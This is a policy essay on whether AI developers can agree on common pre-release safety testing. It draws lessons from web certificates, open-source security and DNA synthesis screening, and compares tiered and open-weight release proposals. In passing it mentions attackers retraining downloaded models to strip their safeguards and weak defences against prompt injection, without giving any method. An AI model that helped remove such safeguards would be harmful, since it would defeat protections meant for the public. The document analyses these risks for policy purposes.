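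The problem is harder if customers care more about speed. If a company that skips testing takes customers worth 3 points instead of 1, A gains 3 by skipping while B tests, compared with 2 if both test. Skipping is better for A whatever B does, and likewise for B, so both skip and end up with nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it. A regulator would have to fine companies that skip, or a hub or large buyer would have to reject their models.

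Testing can also benefit a company whose rivals skip it. Some customers want to see test results, and testing may help the company avoid an expensive accident with its own product. If these benefits add 5 points to the table for any company that tests, a company that tests alone gains 1 point instead of losing 4, which is better than the zero it would get by skipping. It still gains more when its rival tests, but its decision no longer depends on the rival.

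The third step of the argument applies to the first two versions of the game but not the last. It is therefore probably most accurate for misuse tests, especially among small developers whose customers do not ask for results. It is probably less accurate for accident tests, where each company's test protects its own customers.

With ten developers instead of two, a single model outside the standard could remove most of the shared benefit, but only if it matched the tested models in the dangerous ability and was about as easy to obtain and run. If the leading company is four months ahead, its test can protect people for those four months even if nobody else tests. Companies at the frontier therefore have a stronger reason to test than companies that are catching up.

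DeepSeek reported no safety tests for V3.2. Transformer wrote that the model was probably not dangerous, but warned that the omission gave American companies a stronger argument for racing and cutting corners, because they could say that dangerous models would exist anyway.

### Restrictions in autumn 2026

Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* describes two ways the rivalry could develop. Open-weight models might keep improving until precautions by American companies became pointless, or Chinese developers might become reluctant to publish models once they became truly dangerous. Chinese companies' actions in autumn 2026 fit the second better, though the companies acted in different ways and without a common standard.

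The clearest example is Moonshot, which reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro even though people could already download GLM-5.3, a strong model for hacking. A company considering only marginal risk might have concluded that doing so would protect hardly anyone. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model overall a month later, so at least in this case, a developer could limit a dangerous ability without losing its lead in general ability.

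Tencent did the same with Hy4. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its latest flagship is weaker evidence of concern about safety, because it had withheld flagship weights before and a cloud company can earn more from a model that customers cannot run elsewhere. TechNode reports that Alibaba still released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December.

The prospect of regulation, such as China's draft export rules, gives each Chinese developer a reason to be careful even if its rivals are not, and more confidence that those rivals will be careful too. American companies get no such assurance from a Chinese rule, especially if they cannot see what tests it requires.

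Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Chinese officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they presumably saw no unacceptable risk. Those releases also helped spread Chinese technology abroad. The new caution may reflect officials' assessment of the risks and benefits, in which case it could fade if that assessment changed.

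Some closed developers accepted delays in the same months. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. These decisions were about training, not a release test, so they are only indirect evidence about the third step. Still, both companies slowed down while open-weight rivals were a few months behind them. 刘 also doubts that companies will always keep voluntary commitments that conflict with commercial interests.

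The evidence from late 2026 counts against the strong form of the third step, that capable models outside a standard make everyone else give up on safety. A weaker form still holds, because several rules explicitly let developers do less once a rival has released a comparable model. The autumn's restrictions also did not amount to shared testing. *Beyond the Binary* found in February that developers had no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release advanced models openly, and the companies' different choices suggest this was still true in December.

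Without a standard, the restrictions on Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are hard to compare. The phrase "reduced hacking abilities" doesn't show how easily an attacker could restore those abilities. Anyone choosing between the two models would need results from the same worst-case test on both.

Under DeepSeek's tiers, one company's restraint can still affect another. Because DeepSeek grades hacking separately, Kimi K3.1 Pro does not raise the hacking threshold just by leading in general ability. If other developers keep their models' hacking scores down, the threshold stays at the level set by earlier releases, and more of DeepSeek's future models will need a red-line analysis. But the threshold is unlikely to fall, because people who downloaded those earlier models can keep using them.

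## How other fields agreed on common standards

Companies in other industries have had to agree on safety rules with volunteers, charities and competitors who had different reasons to take part. Web certificates, open-source software and DNA synthesis have had very different degrees of success, but all three are useful comparisons for AI because each either mixes commercial and non-commercial producers or has trouble with firms that ignore the rules.

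### Web certificates

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks that the site belongs to the bank. The site supplies a certificate, a small file digitally signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities they trust, known as a root store. If a site's certificate comes from anyone else, the browser shows a warning page.

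Any certificate authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any website. The system is therefore only as secure as its weakest authority, as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, pointed out in *Operation Black Tulip*, its paper on the 2011 failure of the Dutch authority DigiNotar. Browsers trusted about 600 authorities at the time. Attackers broke into DigiNotar and made false certificates for hundreds of sites, including Google and Skype. For almost two months, somebody used them to read email and web traffic in Iran. Judging by DigiNotar's logs, there were about 300,000 victims.

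DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the government about the breach. It also had no complete record of the false certificates, which numbered more than 500 according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Browser makers therefore could not block them one by one and had to stop trusting the whole company. DigiNotar went bankrupt. An independent auditor had checked it every year, yet ENISA notes that it had weak administrator passwords and no antivirus software.

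The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, had started drafting common rules before the attack. It adopted them later in 2011 as the Baseline Requirements, which took effect in July 2012. They specify how an authority must check that an applicant controls a website, what a certificate must contain and when the authority must revoke it. The forum keeps revising them. Its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly‐Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), an August draft, is version 2.2.9. A change needs the support of two thirds of the authorities that vote and a majority of the browser makers.

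Browser makers can punish authorities that break the forum's rules, which the forum itself cannot do. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires authorities to follow the latest Baseline Requirements and says that no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions. If an authority breaks the rules, Google can remove it from Chrome's root store or limit which of its certificates Chrome accepts. Few website owners will pay for a certificate from an authority that Chrome rejects, because most of their visitors would see a warning.

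Browser makers can also set stricter rules than the forum does. In 2019 most authorities voted against a Google proposal to cut the maximum life of certificates to about 13 months. Apple announced the same limit for its own products a few months later, and the authorities had to comply. The agreement is therefore less voluntary than the forum's voting rules suggest.

#### Removing a large authority

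In 2011 ENISA worried that some certificate authorities were too big to fail. Comodo had suffered an attack like DigiNotar's that March, but it had about a quarter of the market, so removing it from browsers' trusted lists would have disrupted websites around the world.

Google faced this problem with Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities. A January 2017 post on a public mailing list drew attention to suspicious Symantec certificates. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations. There had been an earlier incident in 2015.

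Google removed Symantec in stages. Chrome was to reject the company's oldest certificates in the spring of 2018 and the rest in October. Website owners could get replacements from any other trusted authority, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. The process took about 21 months from the first post, and during that time people continued to rely on an authority that Google no longer trusted. But it showed that browser makers could remove even a very large authority if they gave its customers time to switch.

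#### A free authority under the same rules

Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates since 2015. Its parent, the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), reports in its annual review that Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites in 2025, up from 492 million a year earlier. ISRG got 40% of its income from sponsorships, 24% from grants, 23% from contributions and most of the rest from another of its projects (ISRG, 2025).

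Let's Encrypt, the free authority, has to follow the same rules as commercial ones. In May 2026 it found that some of its certificates lacked a required field, so it temporarily stopped issuing certificates, fixed the problem and filed a public report (Let's Encrypt, *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*, 2026). In August it reported itself again because it had forgotten to add a statement of compliance to a policy document by Chrome's deadline (Let's Encrypt, *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation*, 2026). Mozilla also requires it to rehearse a mass revocation every year.

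Let's Encrypt can afford to issue free certificates because the process is largely automated. A website's server requests, installs and renews certificates by itself. Sponsors pay the fixed costs of audits and staff, so a hobbyist can get a free certificate that meets the same standard as a bank's. The encrypted share of Firefox traffic rose from 39% at the start of 2016 to about 80% in late 2025, according to figures quoted by Willison (2025). Browser warnings and other free services also contributed, but a standard that raised the price of a certificate probably would not have spread so far.

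#### Compliance and what still fails

Anyone can inspect a certificate, so researchers can measure compliance directly. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that checks certificates against the rules a computer can test. Errors had fallen sharply since 2012, and only 0.02% of certificates from 2017 contained any. But most of the improvement came from a few large authorities that rarely made mistakes, while many small ones still made them regularly.

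Many of the remaining failures involve paperwork and procedures. In *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, Ben Wilson of Mozilla (2026) reviewed 141 incident reports from those two months. Wilson concluded that most incidents happened because certificate authorities had published compliance information badly or failed to build a rule fully into their software, not because of weak cryptography or reckless behaviour.

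Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* covers 1,690 incidents over a longer period, from 2014 to 2025. The organisations that run root stores discovered 52% of them, and automated outside tools another 14%. The authorities discovered only 9%, although they have full access to their own systems. The data leave out incidents that never became public, so the authorities may catch more of their mistakes than this suggests, but outsiders clearly find many of them.

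Oversight has also declined. Mozilla took part in the discussion of 79% of incidents in 2017 but only 8% in 2025, when Chrome took part in 18%. Microsoft trusts more root certificates than any other browser or operating system maker, but Unmitigated Risk found no recorded comment from it on any of the 1,690 incidents. Browser makers removed 16 authorities, half of them more than 3.2 years after their first known incident.

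In October 2026 a researcher found a much more serious failure at the Indian certificate authority eMudhra. Eight of its intermediate certificates, which an authority uses to sign its customers' certificates, had private keys smaller than 256, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). A proper key has more than 100 digits, but one of eMudhra's was the number 4. Anyone who worked this out could have impersonated any website.

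| Authority | What went wrong | How quickly browser makers acted | What happened to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Attackers made over 500 false certificates | Within about a week of the first public reports | Bankruptcy |
| Symantec, 2017 | Poor oversight of other issuers | Over about 21 months | Sold to DigiCert |
| eMudhra, 2026 | Eight keys that anyone could guess | Within hours in Chrome and Firefox, three days for Microsoft | Left the market |

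The weak keys had been in public certificates for 17 months, and Business Today's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* reports that two independent audits had missed them. The researcher who found them needed only a public database. Outside researchers can also examine open-weight models without special access.

Browser makers acted quickly once they knew. Firefox blocked the certificates in under three hours through a list that it updates in the background, without requiring users to restart. But browser makers can hardly enforce a standard at all outside browsers, because other software does not always receive such lists. Programs written in the language Go, for example, remained at risk until their developers rebuilt them with a corrected version, according to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates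 From Indian Firm eMudhra?*.

Website certificates brought in only about 1% of eMudhra's revenue. Biometric Update's *eMudhra exits SSL/TLS certificate business following cryptographic failure* reports that the company also mentioned rising compliance costs and free competitors when it announced its exit. Three months earlier, the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional chose to leave Chrome's root store after Google found that it did not meet a new rule, according to Mozilla Bugzilla (2026). The rules therefore cost small websites little but are expensive for small authorities. This expense may be acceptable for certificates, because a website owner can easily switch to another authority. A rule that drove small AI developers out of the market would probably meet more resistance.

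### Open-source software

Volunteers write much of the code in commercial products, and the companies selling them often do not know who the volunteers are. No organization controls who may publish code in the way that Google controls its root store. Cooperation on security has therefore depended mostly on shared information and money, and only recently on law.

#### One list of flaws

In the 1990s, security tools often gave the same flaw different names, so an administrator with two warnings could not easily tell whether they referred to the same problem. In 1999 the American nonprofit MITRE started a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each known flaw its own number. The list began with 321 entries, and by 2024 contributors were adding about 40,000 a year.

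More than 400 organisations can now assign CVE numbers, which identify software flaws. Microsoft and Apple assign them for their proprietary products, and the Linux kernel developers and the Python Software Foundation do so for open-source ones. The two kinds of software share one list without difficulty because it requires so little. A CVE number does not oblige anyone to fix the flaw, nor does it show whether the product is safe enough to use.

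Companies and agencies all over the world rely on the CVE list of software vulnerabilities, but the American government pays for it. This dependence on one country's funding has turned out to be a weakness. In April 2025 MITRE, which runs the list, warned that its contract was about to expire, and the government extended it only at the last moment.

#### Heartbleed and the money that followed

OpenSSL is open-source software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let an attacker read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and private keys. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that it affected about half a million trusted websites, or 17% of those with certificates. Anyone could have checked the code during the two years it had been public, but hardly anyone was paid to do so. OpenSSL had one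 full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who handled its finances.

Within weeks a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, pledged $100,000 a year each for at least three years to a new fund at the Linux Foundation. Its spending included two full-time OpenSSL developers. The companies competed with one another and sold plenty of closed software, but they all depended on OpenSSL, and paying for it jointly cost each of them very little.

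The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took over this work in 2020. Its members include technology companies, banks and security firms. In 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java component called Log4j. OpenSSF later proposed spending about $150 million over two years, of which companies initially pledged $30 million. It also publishes a tool that automatically scores projects on their security practices.

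In 2025 OpenSSF published a baseline of security practices with three levels. The lowest is for any project, even one with a single volunteer, and the highest is for projects with many regular users. This limits the work required of small projects, although one can still matter a great deal if thousands of companies build on it. The baseline is voluntary and describes how a project should work, so a project could follow it and still publish a dangerous mistake.

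Download sites have more power than OpenSSF to make a practice compulsory. PyPI, the main site for Python code, has required all its users to log in with a second factor, such as a phone or a security key, since January 2024. Before extending the rule to everyone, it offered maintainers of its most important projects free security keys paid for by Google. Volunteers objected to the extra work, and at least one briefly deleted a popular package in protest, but PyPI went ahead with the rule. A login check costs far less than testing a large AI model.

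#### How many people install the fix

Developers who fix a bug in open-source code cannot make anyone install the fix. For *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Halderman and colleagues scanned the web repeatedly after the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL was disclosed. Most of the popular sites fixed it quickly, but among the million most popular sites, 3% of those that used encryption were still vulnerable almost two months later. Only 10% of the sites known to have been vulnerable replaced their certificates within a month, even though attackers could have stolen their private keys.

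The same problem occurred with Log4j. Sonatype, which runs the main download site for Java components, reported in 2024 that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, three years after the fix. The site kept the old versions because removing them would have broken other people's software. Many users still downloaded them, even though the safe version was just as easy to get and cost the same.

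Better funding has not solved every problem either. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found that someone had hidden a back door in xz, a small compression tool found in most Linux systems. The attacker had spent more than two years gaining the trust of its overworked volunteer maintainer. Freund noticed only because logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than usual. Largely by luck, he found the back door before it reached most systems.

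#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the first broad attempt to put legal duties on the companies that benefit from open-source code. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, but puts no duties on volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose. A manufacturer that uses open-source code in a product must check that code, report any flaw it finds to the maintainer, and share any fix it has written.

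The Act also created a category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that are neither manufacturers nor volunteers. A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. It must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain serious problems. Authorities cannot fine stewards, whereas they can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

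Only part of this applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The main product requirements and the article on stewards apply from 11 December 2027, so it is too early for useful figures on compliance.

The Act treats open and commercial software differently but does not give them separate technical standards. A component that a volunteer wrote has to be good enough for the product that contains it, and the company that sells the product is responsible for checking. In the earlier Heron example, a similar rule would make the health company that built Heron Clinic responsible for testing. The hobbyist behind Kestrel Mini would have no duty to test unless a company started selling it.

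### DNA synthesis

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies. Almost all orders are harmless, but a few could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. A company that screens its orders generally compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. An expert reviews any order that looks suspicious before the company ships it.

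The DNA synthesis industry acted without an attack to prompt it. The most visible warning came in 2006, when a journalist at The Guardian ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a home address. The fragment was harmless, but the supplier had not realised what it was. Scientists had already built a working poliovirus from mail-order DNA in 2002, so it was plausible that someone could build a dangerous virus the same way.

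In 2009 two gene synthesis industry groups were preparing different rules for screening orders. Nature reported at the time that one wanted human experts to review suspicious orders, while two large companies favoured a faster and cheaper automatic check. Critics complained that the automatic check would miss too much. In November five leading companies, including those two, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and adopted a protocol that included expert review. The prospect of a weaker standard had become embarrassing for companies that sold to universities and governments.

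The IGSC, an industry group, estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Capacity is a poor measure of risk, because someone with a suspicious order needs only one supplier that does not check. The consortium does not publish figures on how often its members miss an order they should have stopped.

An outside test suggested that screening often failed. In 2023 researchers at MIT, working with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six sent them, including most of the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in the test. The result shows that IGSC membership was little guarantee that a supplier would stop a skilled customer. It does not show how well screening works against ordinary customers, because the researchers were experts trying to get past the checks.

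Screening software can improve when researchers share the flaws they find. In 2025 Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign toxins in ways that some screening programs did not recognise. They told the software suppliers and spent months helping them write a correction, which several suppliers installed before the study came out. The corrected programs still missed about 3% of the most worrying designs. The screening method has to keep changing, as antivirus software does, but customers and suppliers can keep the same general procedure.

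#### Suppliers outside the agreement

The IGSC cannot stop anyone from selling DNA. Its members pay for their own screening software and experts, an expense that suppliers outside the consortium can avoid. Members have still screened orders since 2009, even though prices have fallen steeply. This counts against the third step of the argument about AI, that companies will give up on a safety measure if capable rivals ignore it.

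The comparison has limits. Screening adds little to the price of most orders and seldom causes a long delay, and a supplier that helped a terrorist might not survive the scandal. A worst-case test of an AI model, by contrast, can take months and may prevent a release. The screeners may also have settled on a level of effort they could manage, which would fit the MIT result.

Free tools have made screening cheaper for small suppliers of synthetic DNA. SecureDNA, a nonprofit foundation, offers a free screening service, and the Geneva organisation IBBIS publishes free open-source software that does the same. A supplier can no longer reasonably claim that it cannot afford to screen, though it still needs someone qualified to review suspicious orders.

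In 2024 ISO published ISO 20688-2, a standard for making synthetic genes that includes screening orders and customers. Suppliers in any country can adopt it, including those that do not want to join an American-led consortium. But it is voluntary unless a law or a buyer requires it.

Governments have been slow to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. The US issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2024 framework would have put pressure on suppliers by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from those that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A bipartisan Senate bill from early 2026 would make screening compulsory. Britain has voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed a binding rule in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. At the end of 2025, 16 years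 after the industry wrote its protocol, neither the US nor the EU had a law requiring every supplier to screen.

### Five conditions

These histories suggest that a common standard is easier to establish under five conditions. First, someone outside the producer can block its access to users. Second, people agree on what to test. Third, small participants can comply at low cost. Fourth, someone can correct a product after release. Fifth, competitors have become convinced, because of a visible failure, that they share a problem.

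The table compares the three fields with AI, and treats hosted models, downloads from hubs and existing copies separately.

| Condition | Web certificates | Open-source software | DNA synthesis | Hosted AI models | AI models on hubs | AI models already copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can refuse access | Yes, browser makers | Partly, download sites and buyers | Partly, each supplier can refuse a customer | Partly, governments, cloud companies and buyers | Partly, the hub | No |
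| Agreed object to test | Yes, the certificate and the authority's procedures | For known flaws, but not for overall safety | Mostly, the order and the customer | Partly, there is no common pass mark | Partly, and tests of modification vary | The file is fixed, but people can change it |
| Low cost for small participants | For websites, but less so for authorities | Yes, for basic practices | Yes, with free tools | No, for a full test | Only if they can reuse earlier results | Nobody has to pay or comply |
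| Correction after release | Yes, in browsers | Yes, if users update | No | Yes | For new downloads only | Only if the user cooperates |
| Visible shared failure | DigiNotar | Heartbleed | Warnings, but no disaster | The July 2026 breach | Misuse, but no single turning point | The same |

No field fully meets all five conditions. Certificates come closest and have the lowest measured error rate, but the figures for the three fields measure things too different to show which condition mattered most. DNA suppliers reached agreement without a gatekeeper, a disaster or any way to recall what they had shipped, but their agreement has proved fairly easy to get around.

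#### Hosted models

Hosted models are a harder case than they seem. The provider keeps control over users after release, but a standard also needs someone who can refuse the provider, as Chrome can refuse to trust a certificate authority. That is difficult with the largest closed developers because they reach their customers directly. An app store could reject the ChatGPT app, for example, but people could still use ChatGPT in a browser.

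Governments have more power over these companies, as the American export controls on two of Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. Large buyers could also refuse untested models. If a few cloud companies, banks and public agencies asked for results from the same test, a provider would have a strong commercial reason to run it. But buyers are less likely than browser makers to act together, because a browser maker protects its own users when it rejects a bad certificate authority, while a bank that demands a test for biological weapons risks mostly protects other people.

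The other missing part is a common pass mark. The Baseline Requirements avoid much of this difficulty because most of their rules are simple to check, such as whether a certificate contains a required field. It is harder to decide how much hacking help from an AI model is too much.

#### Downloads from hubs

Hugging Face is the closest thing open-weight developers have to a root store, but a model works just as well when someone gets it elsewhere. By contrast, a website whose certificate Chrome rejects loses most of its visitors, even if the certificate is technically perfect.

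The cost of compliance for small developers depends on how much of a test they would have to repeat. Let's Encrypt faced a similar problem with small websites. It automated the work of meeting the standard, rather than exempting them from it, and got sponsors to pay for what remained. An AI equivalent could be a free service that reruns refusal tests on derivatives of open-weight models. Many large companies build products on the same models, so they might pay for the service for the same reason they paid for OpenSSL, which their products also relied on.

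Symantec's removal suggests how a hub might deal with a popular model that turned out to be dangerous. It could first block new derivatives, then set a deadline for companies to switch to another model, and finally stop all downloads. This would suit a flaw that mostly caused accidents, but if the model gave real help with a biological weapon, a gradual removal would give attackers months to get a copy.

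#### Copies already made

Hardly any of the conditions hold for existing copies. Judging by the Log4j figures, a fair number of users probably won't install a corrected version from the developer, even when it is free and the danger is well known. Users may also prefer the old version of a model if the new one refuses more of their requests or performs worse at their work.

Some practices from software security would still help. A list like CVE could give each serious flaw in a model its own number and record which versions and known derivatives have it. A hospital could then check whether its model was on the list. Closed and open developers could use the same numbers, as Microsoft and the Linux kernel developers do, without first agreeing on a pass mark. The list would do little to stop a deliberate attacker, who might even use it to find a model with weak safeguards.

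### Where the comparisons break down

The certificate system depends on certificates being worthless until somebody else accepts them. Model weights are useful on their own, so a developer can lose the approval of every hub and regulator and still have a working product to give away. Unlike downloaded models, certificates also expire. By 2029 new ones will last no more than 47 days, according to ISRG, so even software that is never notified of a problem will stop accepting a bad certificate fairly soon.

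Software security relies on users wanting flaws fixed. Website owners wanted Heartbleed fixed because they were among its victims, and users of an AI agent that might delete their files would want that fixed too. But someone who downloads a model because it will help with an attack wants the safeguard to be missing, so a patch that restores it would make the model worse for them.

A DNA supplier sees every order, knows who placed it and can stop it before it ships. Offering hosted access to a model is similar. Publishing weights is more like selling a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA. American guidance from 2023 asks manufacturers to check who buys these machines and to build screening into them, but a skilled owner might disable the screening. Each machine is also expensive and has to be built, whereas someone who buys or anonymously downloads a model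 can make a thousand copies within a day.

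## One standard or several

Some people want shared AI safety rules to set one standard for all models of similar ability, and others want separate rules for models that anyone can download. Both approaches have precedents outside AI. Let's Encrypt has to follow the same certificate rules as its commercial competitors, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives the foundations behind open-source software lighter duties than it gives manufacturers. A large part of the industry opposes new restrictions on open release.

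### One bar for equally capable models

In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons. At about the same time, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 with few restrictions. R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, uses this contrast in *Beyond the Binary* to argue for a common standard. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may well have been less dangerous than Opus 4. But without a common test, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had been too cautious or DeepSeek too careless.

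The think tank proposes tiered release, in which the results of a safety assessment determine how widely a developer may share a model. Its report appeared in July 2025 and again in February 2026.

| Result of the assessment | Who gets access |
|---|---|
| Below the danger thresholds | Anyone can download the weights |
| Above a threshold, but with clear scientific value | Approved researchers can download the weights, and others can use the model in a sandbox without copying it |
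| No safe way to release it | Nobody outside the developer |

The middle tier is modelled on how UK Biobank shares medical data. Researchers apply, show who they are and agree to keep the material secure. Government AI safety institutes would write the thresholds because ISO is too slow. They would also try to agree on them internationally.

However, approved downloads can leak. In 2023 Meta gave the first Llama model only to researchers who applied for it, and copies were circulating online within about a week. A sandbox avoids this, but researchers can run only the experiments its operator allows. The think tank also accepts that a strict policy could leave most of the world without access to some models.

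Besides using tiers to decide who gets a model, developers can stage its release over time. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends this for any open release at or near the frontier. The developer first offers the model only through hosted access or to selected users. Testers then attack it while the developer watches for harm. The developer publishes the weights only if no substantial harm has appeared over "a sufficient time period" and it is confident that it can manage the risks. This period should be longest for models beyond the current frontier.

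The guide does not specify how long the hosted stage needs to be. Moonshot planned to keep Kimi K3 in that stage for only 11 days, enough for a preliminary outside report but not for a month of hostile retraining. xAI also offered Grok-1 as a hosted service before publishing it, but Barrett and colleagues do not know what safety tests xAI ran in between. Watching customers can reveal accidents and common misuse. But an attacker who plans to remove the safeguards has no reason to reveal that plan during the hosted stage, so the developer still has to run the worst-case test itself.

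Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports a version of a single standard. In a July 2026 company statement, he says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. But he says all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to be tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. He thinks open models may pose a higher risk but wants tests to determine whether they do. The tests would need to be global, and he thinks China might take part because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

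Critics object that a single standard would favor closed developers, because a hosted model could meet it with the help of filters, while an open-weight model would have to meet it without them. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Both would slow the companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models, though Amodei says his proposals have little to do with whether those companies publish weights. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says many of the closed companies' safety concerns are "very genuinely held" but that these companies are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

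That conflict of interest is a good reason to keep Anthropic and OpenAI from setting the standard, but it does not show that the standard is wrong. The law firm Mishcon de Reya criticises Anthropic's proposals as likely to favour large companies, but still concludes that regulation should focus on capability and risk rather than on openness alone.

### Separate rules for open models

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that open-weight models will probably need their own regime, because users can change them and developers cannot recall them. Hedlin also wants the US to build more of them. If the US proposed safety rules for open models without having any strong enough to fall under them, China could dismiss the rules as an attempt to cripple its industry. If both countries published frontier models, each would face the same limits it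 asked the other to accept. The best US open-weight model still trails China's.

Hedlin's main proposal is an advance market commitment, which governments have used to encourage vaccine development. The government would publish performance and safety criteria and promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Federal agencies that benefit from running their own models would also favour secure American open-weight ones. Finally, closed developers could sell open developers licences to train on their models' outputs, a practice known as distillation.

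A developer that gives its weights away has trouble raising money, so a large government reward for meeting safety criteria could make safety research profitable where it now isn't. The criteria would be hard to write, because researchers have not agreed on how to test whether safeguards survive modification, and with billions of dollars at stake, developers would optimise for whatever test the government chose. The reward would also do more to prevent accidents than attacks, since criminals would have no reason to switch to the safer models.

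Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes offering developers legal protection instead of money. Leading American developers want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The paper would limit the exemption to developers that promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, with each model released only after it passes an independent risk evaluation. It admits that few models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the developer's trade secrets.

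Another group considers better tools for open developers a higher priority than new rules. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's view that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. Closed models usually come with filters, but developers who download an open model have to assemble their own from tools that often duplicate one another or don't work together. The lack of standard tools makes safety work slower and more expensive.

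Open tools are also easier to check. Some closed filtering services give a verdict without a probability, and François and colleagues point out that developers need those probabilities to calculate some standard measures of accuracy. But the group also found large gaps in safety testing, including too few tests for images and for languages other than English, and weak defences against prompt injection. Better tools would help honest developers most, since attackers can choose not to use them.

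Separate rules for open-source software can also keep a requirement from applying where it doesn't fit. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a 2025 California law that required operating systems to ask for a user's age during account setup. That makes sense for Apple, but some volunteer-run versions of Linux have no central accounts. Lawmakers then exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, change and pass it on.

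The same exemption in an AI safety law would be a serious mistake because it would cover DeepSeek as well as hobbyists. Slater does not want developers exempted just for being open, and argues that duties should depend on what each party knows and controls. The Berkeley guide similarly assigns each task to whoever has much better information or ability to do it. Under this approach, the original developer would run the worst-case test and the company deploying the model would test its own agent, whether or not the weights were public.

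The distinction between open and closed models is also a difficult basis for a law, because a model can change category, as Kimi K3 did within weeks. If the rules for open models were lighter, developers could publish weights to avoid the stricter rules for closed models. If the rules for open models were stricter, some developers would keep harmless models private.

### No added burden on open release

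Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley in July 2026 by coming close to the best American models. Reports followed that officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined to sign, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports.

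The letter argues that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. Many companies can host the same model and compete on price, and customers can keep their data and leave a provider they dislike. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The June export controls on two of Anthropic's models illustrate this, since no government could have taken away a model people had already downloaded. The power to withdraw a closed model is a safeguard if the model is dangerous, but it also means customers can lose a model they depend on.

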